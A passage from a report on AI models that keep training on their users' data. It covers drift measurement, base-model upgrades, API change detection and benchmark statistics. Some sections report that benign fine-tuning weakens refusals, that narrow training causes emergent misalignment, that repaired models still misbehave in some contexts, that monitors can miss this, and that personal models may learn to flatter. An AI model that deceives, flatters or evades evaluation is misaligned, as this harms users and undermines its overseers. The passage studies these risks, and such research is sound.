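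Liu and colleagues write, "What is inherited is the reference." They do not claim that the release's test results apply to the updated model. The released file still does two of the three jobs, as a zero point and a state to return to, but the test report describes only the release.

An ordinary adapter kept separate from the base model already gives a provider that much. In-Cell Learning adds a check that works after merging. An auditor with the released file can confirm, weight by weight, that the model in use has stayed within known limits. That could be useful if providers merge updates, but it matters less if they keep adapters separate, as most will want to. The tanh formula may not be the best way to stay inside the cells. On a four-billion-weight model, a LoRA adapter trained at a tenth of the learning rate and then clipped to the cells recalled 97.6% of the facts, against 96.9% for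 the new method, and did less damage to text prediction. The experiments expanded the weights to 16 or 32 bits to run the updated models, so nobody has yet shown that this works with the low memory use that makes 4-bit files attractive.

### When the provider replaces the base model

The provider will eventually release a better base model. This already happens often on phones. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apple changed its on-device model at least three times in the year or so up to June 2026. Apple's documentation ties each adapter to a particular version of the model.

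A new generation of a model often has a different architecture. Between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3.5-2B, two small open models from Alibaba, the number of layers drops from 28 to 24, three quarters of the layers use a different mechanism, and the vocabulary grows from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000. Some of the matrices that the old adapter modifies don't exist in the new model, so the adapter doesn't load.

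A smaller refresh, where the provider trains the same model further without changing its shape, is riskier in one way, because the old adapter loads without an error. Training fitted BA to the old weights W₀, but the user now gets W₁ + BA, a combination nobody has trained or tested. Chen and colleagues measured the effect on 19 people's personal film-tagging adapters. After a refresh of Qwen3-4B, the copied adapters were 7.2 points less accurate on average than the old personal models, and 18 of the 19 users were worse off. The new combination got 23% of the answers wrong that the old models had got right.

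Companies that serve many adapters have the same problem. *ReLoRA* (2026) tested old adapters on several updated versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and found that the result depends on the kind of training that changed the base model. *LoRA-X* (2025) describes adapters that can move between related base models without retraining because each adapter is confined to directions that the base model's weights already use. Its demonstrations transfer a visual style from one image generator to another, so they provide little evidence about whether a person's habits would carry over between language models.

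Retraining works well if the data still exists. In two upgrades from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5, the provider's general film-tagging adapter scored 15.4 and 12.1 points below users' old personal models, while new adapters trained on each user's own history scored 2.4 and 2.3 points above them. But retraining requires the phone to keep the film descriptions and the user's chosen tags indefinitely in case there is another upgrade, and privacy rules discourage keeping personal data that long.

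*Heirloom* avoids keeping the tags by using the old personal model as a teacher. Before the switch, the phone runs the old model on stored film descriptions and saves the probability it gives to each of 15 tags. It then unloads the old model, since the two models may not fit in memory together, and trains an adapter for the new base model to give similar probabilities. On film tagging, this kept accuracy at its old level and within 1.7 points of the accuracy from retraining on the real tags. For the four-billion-weight model, the process took 38 minutes on a OnePlus 15 phone and used 20% of the battery.

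But the method copies the old model's behaviour, including its mistakes. In the nightly training experiment by Dennis and colleagues, a model wrongly learned that a real Python function doesn't exist. If a user's old model had learned an error like this, the new adapter could pick it up, and no conversation would be left to trace it to.

When an upgrade changes the shapes of the weight matrices, the old weights can't be subtracted from the new ones, so the old release no longer works as a reference for weights. It still works as a reference for behaviour, because the provider can run the old personal model, the new base model and the new personal model on the same fixed inputs to separate what the upgrade changed from what the user's adapter changes. Returning to the earlier state requires both the old base and the old adapter. *Heirloom* replaces the old adapter once the migration is done,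 so a user who dislikes the result can't go back unless the phone saved both.

### Checking which model a service is running

Users of a hosted service see a model's answers but not its weights, so they can't easily tell whether the reference model has changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew wide attention to this problem in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions about whether numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked, while the older GPT-3.5 improved. OpenAI had labeled the two versions with different dates, so the study doesn't show that a provider changed a model secretly.

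To find undisclosed changes, someone has to test the same named version again and again, which used to be expensive. By one estimate, running the test from *Model Equality Testing* every hour for a year would cost $146 for a single model at GPT-4.1 prices. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, reduced this to 14 cents. Their method sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token back, together with the probabilities that the model gave to the likeliest tokens. These vary slightly from one request to the next, so the method averages the logarithm of each token's probability over several requests. If āᵢ is the average for token i in one period and b̄ᵢ the average in another, the test statistic for n tokens is

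S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

To decide whether S is too large to be due to chance, the test pools the answers from both periods, splits them at random many times, and counts how often the gap is at least as large as S.

In laboratory tests, this method detected a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA updates were the hardest to detect, because one LoRA step moved the weights of a small model about 3,000 times less than one full step did. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 hosted models for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. A suspected change could come from new server software rather than new weights, and no provider confirmed any of them. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The method also requires a service to reveal probabilities, and only 23% of the services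 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, did so.

This monitoring used a moving reference. It compared the latest 24 hourly answers with the 24 before them and raised an alarm only when the difference was unusually large. A model that changed a little every day might never have triggered an alarm.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that compares every check with the same starting sample and needs only the text of the answers. It uses prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice. With randomness set to zero, a model should always give its top choice, but on these prompts it switches between the two. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie, and one of the answers disappears. The researchers recorded 50 answers to each of up to five such prompts per service, then collected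 three more every day. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 services changed in a lasting way. In one case, according to Together AI's public changelog, the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to an entirely different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, while customers who had not read the changelog were still requesting the old one by name.

Resellers may also supply a different model from the one they name. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined companies that sell access to other firms' models. At one reseller, the answers sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 were statistically different from the official ones on two sets of hard questions. Passing the test would not have certified the reseller, according to the paper, because the test covers only the answers it samples.

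All these methods are designed to detect change. If a user's model trains every night, a sensitive test could correctly report a change every morning, but the reports would be useless. A provider could make the tests useful again by letting auditors send requests with the adapter switched off. Those answers should match the released model's for as long as the provider keeps that base model, and a mismatch would mean the provider had changed something all its users share.

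Checking the personal part is harder. Between nightly updates, a user's model should match the last saved checkpoint, and the same tests could confirm that it does. But for a hosted personal model, usually only the provider has that checkpoint, so an auditor would be comparing the provider's service with the provider's own file.

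## How a user's model drifts in ability and in safety

A model that trains on its user's conversations every night changes slightly each time, and the provider needs to know how much it has changed and whether any of the changes did harm. Drift is a change in a model's behaviour relative to a stated reference model. Damage is a change for the worse, so somebody has to decide what counts as worse. For example, a model that starts answering its user in Portuguese has drifted a long way from the released model, but it isn't damaged if the user wanted Portuguese.

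*RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely in products, measures drift between consecutive versions of a system as the probability that they treat the same request differently:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is what version t does with request x, such as answering it, declining it or passing it to a person. If 30 of 1,000 test requests get different treatment after an update, D is 3%. A nonzero value "is not itself a failure", according to the paper, because the new treatment may be better, but the engineer learns which 30 requests to look at. If the old version answered a question correctly and the new one answers it wrongly, that request doesn't add to D, because both versions answered it. Finding such errors requires scoring the answers.

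### One row per checkpoint, one column per task

*Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros, 2026) measured both drift and accuracy in three models small enough for a laptop (Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 3.5 0.8B). Each model first learned to classify central-bank statements by whether they favour higher interest rates, lower rates or neither, then to answer school science questions, and then to solve arithmetic problems. Each task had 500 training examples. The researchers trained the same rank-8 adapter on each task in turn, without rehearsing earlier material, and ran everything with three random seeds. The tasks stand in for a person's changing needs, and none of the data came from an actual user.

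After each stage, Paula and colleagues tested the model on all three tasks, including those it had not yet been trained on. The table shows Llama's results in percent, where aₖ,ⱼ is the accuracy on task j after k stages of training and a₀,ⱼ is the base model's accuracy. Most of these values follow by subtraction from the gains and averages in the paper.

| Llama 3.2 1B | Central-bank statements | Science | Arithmetic |
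|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.0 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| After training on central-bank statements | 53.0 | 64.3 | 43.8 |
| After training on science | 50.7 | 78.7 | 44.0 |
| After training on arithmetic | average with science: 60.6 | average with statements: 60.6 | 24.3 |

Two standard measures summarise such a table. Backward transfer is the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks between the moment the model learned them and the end of all K stages:

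BWT = (1/(K−1)) Σ (aₖ,ⱼ − aⱼ,ⱼ), with k = K and j running from 1 to K−1

Llama's accuracy on the first two tasks averaged 65.8% just after it learned each one and 60.6% at the end of training. Its backward transfer is therefore −5.2 points, where a negative value means forgetting.

Forward transfer is the average effect of earlier training on tasks that the model has not reached yet:

FWT = (1/(K−1)) Σ (aⱼ₋₁,ⱼ − a₀,ⱼ), with j running from 2 to K

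Llama's science accuracy rose by 12.3 points before it had any science training, but its arithmetic accuracy fell by 6.6 points before it had any arithmetic training. Forward transfer, the average of these two changes, is about +2.9 points, which hides both the large gain in science and the loss in arithmetic.

The three models finished in very different places, although they had the same training data and settings.

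| Model | Average accuracy, base | Average accuracy, end | Backward transfer | Arithmetic, base to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 40.4 | 32.0 | −19.3 | 37.1 to 13.6 |
| Qwen | 38.0 | 59.1 | +3.0 | 37.1 to 37.9 |
| Llama | 42.5 | 48.5 | −5.2 | 50.6 to 24.3 |

Paula and colleagues describe both Gemma and Llama as worse than their base models at the end, but Llama was worse only at arithmetic, where its accuracy fell by half. Its average score rose by six points, so someone who used the model mainly for arithmetic could not tell from that average that it had become worse for them.

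Arithmetic scores fell most during the stage that was supposed to teach arithmetic, by between 11 and 21 points across all three models. A likely reason is that the training answers contained only the final number, so the models learned to skip the working, but the paper doesn't test this explanation. If it is right, the models got worse by learning from examples that were all correct, which could easily happen with a user's own data too.

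### Distance from the base model

Accuracy needs questions with known answers. KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) only needs prompts, because it compares two models' predictions with each other. Paula and colleagues kept a reference set R, a fixed set of inputs that they never trained on. For each input x, a model gives every possible next token y a probability. If p₀ is the base model's probability and pₖ the updated model's, then

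KL(x) = Σ pₖ(y|x) log[pₖ(y|x) / p₀(y|x)]

where the sum runs over all tokens. In words, it is the average, over the tokens the updated model would produce, of how much likelier each one has become on a logarithmic scale. The drift score is the mean of KL(x) over R, and it is zero if the two models make identical predictions. With an adapter, the provider can get p₀ by switching the adapter off.

Suppose the base model gives two tokens a 50% chance each, and the updated model gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or 0.37, which is about the same as Qwen's after two tasks. By the end, Qwen had reached 3.27, Llama 3.80 and Gemma 8.02. A model would reach 8 if it always chose a token that the base model had given a 1 in 3,000 chance. The gap between Gemma's two most likely tokens had also narrowed considerably.

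Large drift did not reliably indicate damage. Qwen had a divergence of 3.27, and its average accuracy rose by 21 points. When the researchers reversed the task order, Gemma finished with a divergence of 7.45 and an average accuracy of 40.7%, almost the same as its base model's.

Across all 18 updated checkpoints from both orders, the correlation between divergence and average accuracy was −0.683. It was −0.847 in the original order but only −0.286 in the reversed order, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with nine checkpoints. The pooled figure is also less certain than it looks, because the 18 checkpoints come from three models and aren't independent observations.

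That makes it hard to choose a drift level that should trigger an alarm. Suppose a provider had seen only the original order and set the threshold at 3.5. The alarm would go off for Llama at the end, when its arithmetic score had halved, but not for Qwen, which had improved. It would also go off for Gemma after the science stage, when its average was still above its base. In the reversed order, Qwen finished with more drift than Llama, at 3.36 against 3.17, and neither would trigger the alarm. Paula and colleagues would like such thresholds to stop training or restore an old checkpoint automatically, but they say the measure needs more validation first. For now, it seems more useful for choosing which models to test properly.

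Another weakness of their version of the measure is that it uses only the first token of the reply. The training taught the models to answer with a bare letter or number, so a model that now begins with "B" where it used to begin with "The" will show a large divergence even if it gives the same answer. Some of the drift in these experiments probably reflects only a change of format.

### How fast a model can follow its user

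A personal model would more likely learn from reactions than from prepared exercises. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, describe Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), an update rule that needs only ordinary conversation. Say a user asks for a yes or a no, the model answers "yes" and adds a sentence of explanation, and the user complains about the extra sentence. The method runs the model over its own answer again, this time with the complaint included in the prompt, and compares the probabilities of each token:

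Aᵢ = log[π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍₁…ᵢ₋₁₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍₁…ᵢ₋₁₎)]

Here x is the conversation up to the answer, yᵢ is the answer's i-th token, o is the user's next message, and π is the model's probability. The extra sentence is less likely when the complaint is in the model's context, so A is negative for that sentence's tokens and training makes them less likely. If the user changes the subject instead, the two probabilities are nearly equal and the model hardly changes.

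To measure how quickly a model drifts, Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user who likes short, casual summaries that a beginner can follow. A judge compared summaries from the updated model with summaries from its base model, Qwen3-4B. The judge preferred the updated model more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions and more than 95% after 200. A user who responds to ten answers a day would reach 50 within a working week. In another run, the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed what it had learned.

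One larger model, Qwen3-8B, played both the user and the judge in the summary test, which probably made the user more consistent than a real person would be. Real users also often react to the task rather than to style. The 85% is best read as a sign of how quickly such a model can change when the feedback is all consistent.

Learning this fast did not have to reduce general ability much. Qwen3-4B was one of the models also trained on 14,000 real conversations pooled from many users. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, went from 58.1 to 58.0, and its score for following instructions rose from 81.9 to 83.2. It lost 1.2 points on a set of hard maths and coding prompts. When the same model was instead trained to imitate the assistant's answers in those conversations, MMLU-Pro fell to 51.2 and instruction following to 73.2. Many of the answers came from older, weaker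 models, so imitation was bound to do badly here. Still, the two runs used the same conversations and differed only in the update rule, and only imitation made the model clearly worse.

### What personal training does to everything else

In *From Retrieval to Weights*, Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026) collected the web pages in 150 participants' Google search histories and trained a separate Qwen3-0.6B adapter on each person's pages. An adapter raised the probability of each token by an average of about 46% on unseen pages from the same person and about 31% on other participants' pages. Some of what an adapter learned was therefore clearly specific to its person, but most was not.

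The participants had also taken a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and personal training did not make the models better at predicting their answers. The model's preferred option matched the participant's answer 33.7% of the time before training and 32.9% after, which is not a significant difference. If training had made a model resemble the person, it should have predicted that person's answers better, including the wrong ones. Instead, training moved probability toward the correct options and away from the wrong ones that the participant had picked. The models had learned some of what was on the pages, whether or not the reader had remembered it.

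This experiment also shows that a scoring method can easily make a model seem to have lost knowledge when it has gained some. A common way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. The adapted models did no better than chance by this method, because training on plain web text had damaged their ability to answer with a letter. When Wigbels and colleagues scored the text of the options instead, adapted models got 70% to 72% of a set of control questions right, against 50% for the base model.

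*User as Engram* (Li, 2026) argues that training an adapter on facts can have side effects too. A LoRA adapter is active in every calculation, so one that makes the name of someone's cardiologist more likely also shifts the model's predictions about everything else. Li trained adapters on the facts of 20 invented users and measured the prediction error on unrelated text. On a small base model with 1.2 billion weights, the error more than tripled. Li used 1,500 training steps for each fact, which is heavy training, so this result is probably closer to a worst case than to the effect of a typical nightly update.

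How much harm a user would notice depended on the base model. Li asked questions that required some reasoning about the stored facts. With the weak base, the adapter made answers worse for 85% of users. With four instruction-tuned models of three to eight billion weights, it made answers worse for 0% to 20% of users, and answers improved on average. Li interprets this to mean that a stronger model still has the disturbance but can overcome it by reasoning.

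Li's alternative stores facts in an Engram model, which contains a large table of numbers. At each point in a text, the model uses the last few tokens to look up certain rows. To add a fact, the system changes only the rows that belong to one phrase, such as "my cardiologist is". When that phrase doesn't occur, the model reads the same rows as before and its output is bit-for-bit identical. On the unrelated text, the error rose by 0.00005 bits per byte, compared with 1.78 for the LoRA adapters. A hundred facts take up about 88 kilobytes.

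One drawback of this precision is that the model won't find the fact if the user phrases the question differently, unless the system has also stored it under that phrasing. The model also can't combine two stored facts without help, so Li adds a reasoning adapter that all users share. The method requires a base model built with such a table, and the ones Li tested are small.

Local edits would make a reference set much less informative. If none of its prompts contains the phrase that triggers an edit, the measured drift is exactly zero, even if the stored fact is false. For example, a model that had learned the wrong dose for a medicine would show no drift, even though its answer about that dose would be dangerous.

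### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Providers train their models to refuse certain requests, and these refusals are easier to disturb than most skills. In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even if the training data contains nothing harmful. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) repeated this on a much larger scale, with 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. Refusal weakened in 84 of the 138, meaning that the share of harmful requests the version complied with rose by at least ten percentage points.

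How often a model complied with harmful requests after training depended heavily on the kind of data. Llama-3.1-8B originally complied with 0.7% of them. This rose to between 34% and 59% after training on general collections of instructions and helpful answers, or on similar coding examples, but stayed between 0.3% and 1.4% after training on school maths problems or medical exam questions. The other models mostly followed the same pattern, but OLMo-2-13B's compliance rose by 23 to 35 percentage points after training on the maths problems.

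Training the same model on the same data with a different random seed also changed the result, by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. In four of the 40 combinations of model and data, some seeds weakened refusal by the researchers' definition and others did not, so a provider couldn't safely assume that two users with similar histories have models that refuse equally often.

This is a concern for personal assistants, because the data they train on looks more like the general instructions than the maths problems. Dennis and colleagues, for instance, used only conversations in which the assistant helps for their nightly training. The weakening also starts early. In the runs that Cao and colleagues followed closely, compliance eventually rose by 22 points, 9 of them in the first eighth of the training.

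The fine-tuned models still represented harmful and harmless requests differently. Cao and colleagues fitted probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input, to the original models and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes separated harmful from harmless requests as well as they had in the original models. This held for all 138 models, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the last position before the reply begins, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original size in the models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others.

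So the model still has the information, but that information leads to a refusal less often. This is somewhat encouraging for repair, since a provider may not need to teach the distinction again. However, the probes show only that the information is present, and the paper makes no claim about what causes the change. The probes were also less accurate on requests from collections other than those used to fit them.

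Findings differ on how safe maths data is. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial safety losses in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after training on the same school maths problems, whereas Cao and colleagues found Llama-3.1-8B almost unchanged. Different training settings or safety tests could explain this. Either way, a provider shouldn't treat any type of data as safe without testing its own update rule.

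These results all come from a single round of fine-tuning, whereas a personal model might go through hundreds. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) discusses systems that train on many users' devices and repeatedly merge the results into a shared model. It describes "alignment erosion", in which each round makes the model slightly less safe and the next round starts from that weakened model, while accuracy on the users' tasks stays high. This is a hypothetical scenario that the paper does not measure, but the single-round results don't rule it out.

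### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, after they fine-tuned it to write insecure code, began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as recommending violence as a way to make money quickly. They called this emergent misalignment. Their best-known figure, a misalignment rate of 20%, came from eight questions they selected because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

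*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the experiment with 240 prompts. It compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code, which separates this effect from the general loss of safety that any fine-tuning can cause. GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it with both random seeds. Both have more than 200 billion weights. Three other models showed it with only one seed.

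The misbehaviour usually appeared late, after the model had mostly learned its task. In five of the seven runs where Schreiber and Goldstein saw it, stopping before it appeared would have kept at least 90% of the new skill; in the other two, it would have kept 75% and 87%. Stopping early therefore suits a company training one model for one task, but it suits personal memory less well. In the nightly training by Dennis and colleagues, recall of the user's facts kept improving long after the usual signal to stop, so a provider would have a reason to train for longer.

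*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) argues against describing the effect with one number. Its benchmark, EMERGE, measures eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and dangerous advice. For each kind, it compares the fine-tuned model with the original on the same prompts. It leaves out prompts on the subject of the training, because a model trained on bad medical advice can give more of it without having generalised. It also tracks capability, since a model that has become incoherent can look misaligned. Across eight models and 13 training sets, models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour often misbehaved in quite different ways.

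The benchmark is a good example of measuring drift from a stated reference, but Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset. Some of the differences between profiles may therefore be due to chance, since in three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models the effect appeared with some random seeds and not with others.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also suggests that the effect is less stable than it first seemed. It initially found that a few good examples could cure a misaligned model almost immediately, but the cure turned out to depend largely on the lengths of the training answers. Once these were evened out, the models could switch repeatedly between misaligned and aligned.

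Ordinary users are more likely to end up with weakened refusals than with emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment has mostly required training sets full of bad answers, and in EMERGE, control models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost none of it. But users don't check their own data for bad answers. A developer whose projects are full of security holes supplies insecure code every day, and an automatic process can add its own mistakes. It would be worth testing whether a small share of such data is enough to cause emergent misalignment.

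### Repairs

The most thorough remedy would be to repeat the original safety training after each user's update, but *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a lighter method, calls this computationally prohibitive for a service with many customised models. Some alternatives harden the base model before anyone customises it. Others limit the update during training, and still others repair the model afterwards with a short round of safety examples or a correction added directly to the weights.

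A repair that works for many users at once would suit personal models best. *SafeGene* (2026) describes a safety adapter that a provider can reuse on models that keep receiving new task or user data. In the paper's tests, the adapter restored much of the lost safety and preserved accuracy on the new tasks.

Protecting a model's safety during training can reduce how much it learns. In one of *RefusalGuard*'s tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.5% on maths problems after ordinary LoRA training and 63.5% with the method's safeguard. A model that appears repaired may also still misbehave. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three remedies already used in production reduced misbehaviour, but what remained appeared only in particular contexts, some of them entirely harmless. Stopping training early had a similar result in one of Schreiber and Goldstein's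 two main models, which behaved well on ordinary prompts but as badly as the fully trained version on adversarial ones. An evaluator could pass such a model if none of the test prompts triggered the misbehaviour.

### Who trains the model last

Safety training comes near the end of a frozen model's development, and nothing changes the weights afterward, so the developer has final control over how the model is trained. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage and argues that it will disappear in models that keep learning. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, by Samuel Knoche, had raised the related worry that much alignment research assumes frozen weights.

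The argument is partly about incentives. A developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour before release, but afterwards the model trains on whatever its job rewards. The essay compares this to how people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and how people who sell for a living often get better at manipulation. A personal model that learns from its owner's approval could similarly learn to flatter. The essay considers the danger much greater if nobody can read the updates and they are unbounded, meaning that the model can move arbitrarily far from the checkpoint the developer tested. Adapters are hard to read, and whether they are bounded depends on the provider.

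One objection is that freezing a model isn't safe either. *Position* (2026), which favours letting deployed reinforcement-learning systems keep learning, argues that as the world changes, a fixed system either gets worse or needs people to step in, and that further learning could help a system adapt to new safety rules. This is a fair point about robots and control systems, but it is weaker for a chat assistant, which the provider can replace with a newer tested version.

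A well-designed update doesn't have to overwrite what came before. SDPO left general skills nearly intact and let a model add new preferences while keeping earlier ones. In-Cell Learning kept over 92% of what each batch had taught, and Li's edits changed nothing outside the phrases they targeted. Most of the maths and medical training in the experiments by Cao and colleagues also did not change refusals.

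But most of this evidence concerns skills, facts and preferences that don't conflict with the new data. The simulated user's old preferences survived when the new ones were compatible with them and disappeared when the user wanted the opposite. When a model refuses a request, the user wants the opposite, at least at that moment. If the user complains each time, SDPO has no mechanism for treating that complaint differently from one about long summaries. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could reward answers that break the provider's rules, and that the method alone can't distinguish good feedback from harmful feedback.

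*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that the provider train the model a little on the assistant's intended character every day, before the updated model goes back into use. It also suggests holding back any update until a monitor has approved the output that the model would learn from. The monitor would stop a model from learning from a plainly bad answer. It would probably miss the kind of weakening that Cao and colleagues measured, because a monitor that checked their training examples one by one would have found nothing wrong with them.

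## What a benchmark score describes when there are many models

When each user's model keeps learning, a provider can still publish a single benchmark score for the product, such as 74%. But readers can't tell which model the score describes or, if it summarizes many models, how it was calculated.

When each user has a different model, a reported benchmark score might be the base model's, which is the easiest to measure. It might also be the average over all users' models, a low percentile such as the score that nine in ten of those models exceed, or the score of the worst model. The provider could also report how much each user's model has improved over the base model on that user's own tasks, or how fast the models are still improving.

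These numbers can rank two products differently. Suppose an evaluator tests ten users' models from each product after three months, each on that user's own tasks. Product A's base model scores 70 on every user's tasks, and its users' models now score 71, 72, 73, 74, 74, 75, 75, 76, 77 and 78. Product B's base model scores 62, and its users' models score 45, 74, 78, 79, 80, 81, 82, 83, 84 and 84. A month earlier, the users' models averaged 72.5 for A and 76.5 for B.

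| What the score stands for | Product A | Product B | Better product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70 | 62 | A |
| Average over users' models | 74.5 | 77.0 | B |
| Low percentile (second lowest of ten) | 72 | 74 | B |
| Worst model | 71 | 45 | A |
| Average gain over the base model | 4.5 | 15.0 | B |
| Rise in the average during the last month | 2.0 | 0.5 | A |

Most people would be better off with B, but one of B's users has a model that scores 17 points lower than the released model. A company buying for its whole staff might care most about the average, and a regulator about the worst model.

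Differences like the one in the last row occur in practice. *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (2026) studies how an assistant can learn what to remember about each user, and measures improvement over ten stages of each user's history. An untrained method began near or below the shared baseline and kept improving. A pre-trained method helped immediately but improved little afterwards, so how the two compare depends on when the evaluator tests them.

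Measuring the gain requires each user's own tasks, because an adapter that helps its owner can work badly for other people. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* tested this with Amazon reviews, scoring generated reviews by their word overlap with what the user wrote. One shared adapter scored 33.06, personal adapters scored 34.08, and adapters generated from a different user's reviews scored 31.93. A public test that is the same for everyone could miss most of a personal model's gain, or even show a loss.

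### Looking past the average

"The average over users" is ambiguous because an evaluator can count every question equally or every person equally. If one user supplies 910 test questions and their model gets 90% right, while nine others supply ten questions each and their models get 60% right, the average is 87.3% by question and 63% by person.

Researchers in personalised federated learning have dealt with this problem for years. Federated learning trains a model on data that stays with separate devices or organisations, called clients, and personalised federated learning gives each client its own version of the model. *Clust-PSI-PFL* (2025) weights each client's accuracy by the amount of data it has, so heavy users count for more in the average. *pFL-Bench* (2022) reports both weighted and unweighted averages, along with the spread between clients, the accuracy at the bottom tenth, and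 the accuracy gap between clients that took part in training and those that didn't.

That last gap matters because most users of a large service will have contributed nothing to its development. *Motley* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) therefore divided the clients themselves into training, validation and test groups. It also split each test client's examples in half, personalised the model on one half and scored it on the other. For posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, it trained on each person's older posts and tested on newer ones. This is the right order for a personal assistant, which will have to answer future questions, but the other datasets with many clients had no dates.

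A mean score can hide clients with poor models. *From Classifier Heads to Encoder Prototypes* (Dehghanpour, Noori and colleagues, 2026) compared image classifiers across 20 clients by the mean, the worst client's score, and the average of the bottom 20%. The paper's method roughly matched the strongest alternatives on the mean but had the highest overall scores on the other two measures.

The order of the calculation also matters, as *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?* (2026) points out. Suppose four users each have their own model. One model scores 40 in maths and 90 in writing, another scores the reverse, and the other two score 90 in both. If the evaluator averages the lower half of the scores in each subject separately, the result is 65 for both. If the evaluator first takes each user's lower score and then averages the lower half of those, the result is 40, which shows that half the users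 have a model with a serious weakness.

None of these figures gives the worst case for a large service. On average, about 5% of the population will do worse than the "worst client" in a random sample of 20. In a service with a million users, that is roughly 48,000 people. The worst score also tends to fall as the sample grows, so "worst client" results from benchmarks with different numbers of clients aren't comparable.

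### Why more questions cannot replace more users

An estimate of the average over users' models can be wrong because the evaluator happened to pick unusual questions, or because the evaluator happened to pick unusual users. If m randomly chosen users' models each answer n questions of their own, the standard error is given by

SE² = σ²/m + s²/(mn)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the users' true scores, and s² is the variance of a single answer within one user's test. More questions reduce only the second term, and more users reduce both. For example, if the average score is 75% and the standard deviation between users is 10 points, s² is about 0.18.

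| Users | Questions per user | Questions in total | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.5 |

With 100 users, the error can't fall below 1 point no matter how many questions the evaluator asks, because extra questions only measure the same 100 models more precisely. Testing 1,000 users' models gives half that error with a tenth of the questions. If all the models answer the same questions, there is a third source of error, because the questions may happen to be easy and raise every model's score. Adding users doesn't remove this error.

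Existing benchmarks differ widely in how many users they cover and how many questions they have for each. LaMP is a widely used set of personalisation tasks, and the source of Tan and colleagues' film-tagging and headline tests. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of LaMP's news-sorting task with 6,033 questions from 49 users, about 123 each, and a version of its product-rating task with 112 questions from 101 users, about one each. The news-sorting task can measure each user's model fairly well, but it covers few users. The product-rating task covers twice as many, but one question per user is too few to tell whether any particular person's model is good.

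### No failures in 3,000 models

Safety testing often looks for something rare, such as a model that has stopped refusing dangerous requests. Suppose an evaluator draws 3,000 users' models at random and finds no failures. If a fraction p of all models fail, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

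p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%

If n randomly sampled models all pass a test, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 3,000 models, that bound is about 0.1%. In a service with 100 million users, each with their own model, as many as 100,000 models could fail at that bound, though the true number could be zero.

To lower the bound to 100 failing models, the evaluator would need about three million clean results. One failure in the sample of 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%, or 158,000 models. The calculation assumes that the test detects every failing model. If it detects only half of them, the bound for a clean sample of 3,000 doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%.

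Asking more questions helps with that last problem, because a longer test is more likely to expose a bad model, but it doesn't test the models outside the sample. If one person's model answers three thousand questions without a failure, it probably fails on fewer than 0.1% of such questions, but this result doesn't measure anyone else's model. The bound also applies only to the models as they were on the day the sample was drawn, and with nightly training they will all have changed by the next morning.

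### Simulated users and volunteers

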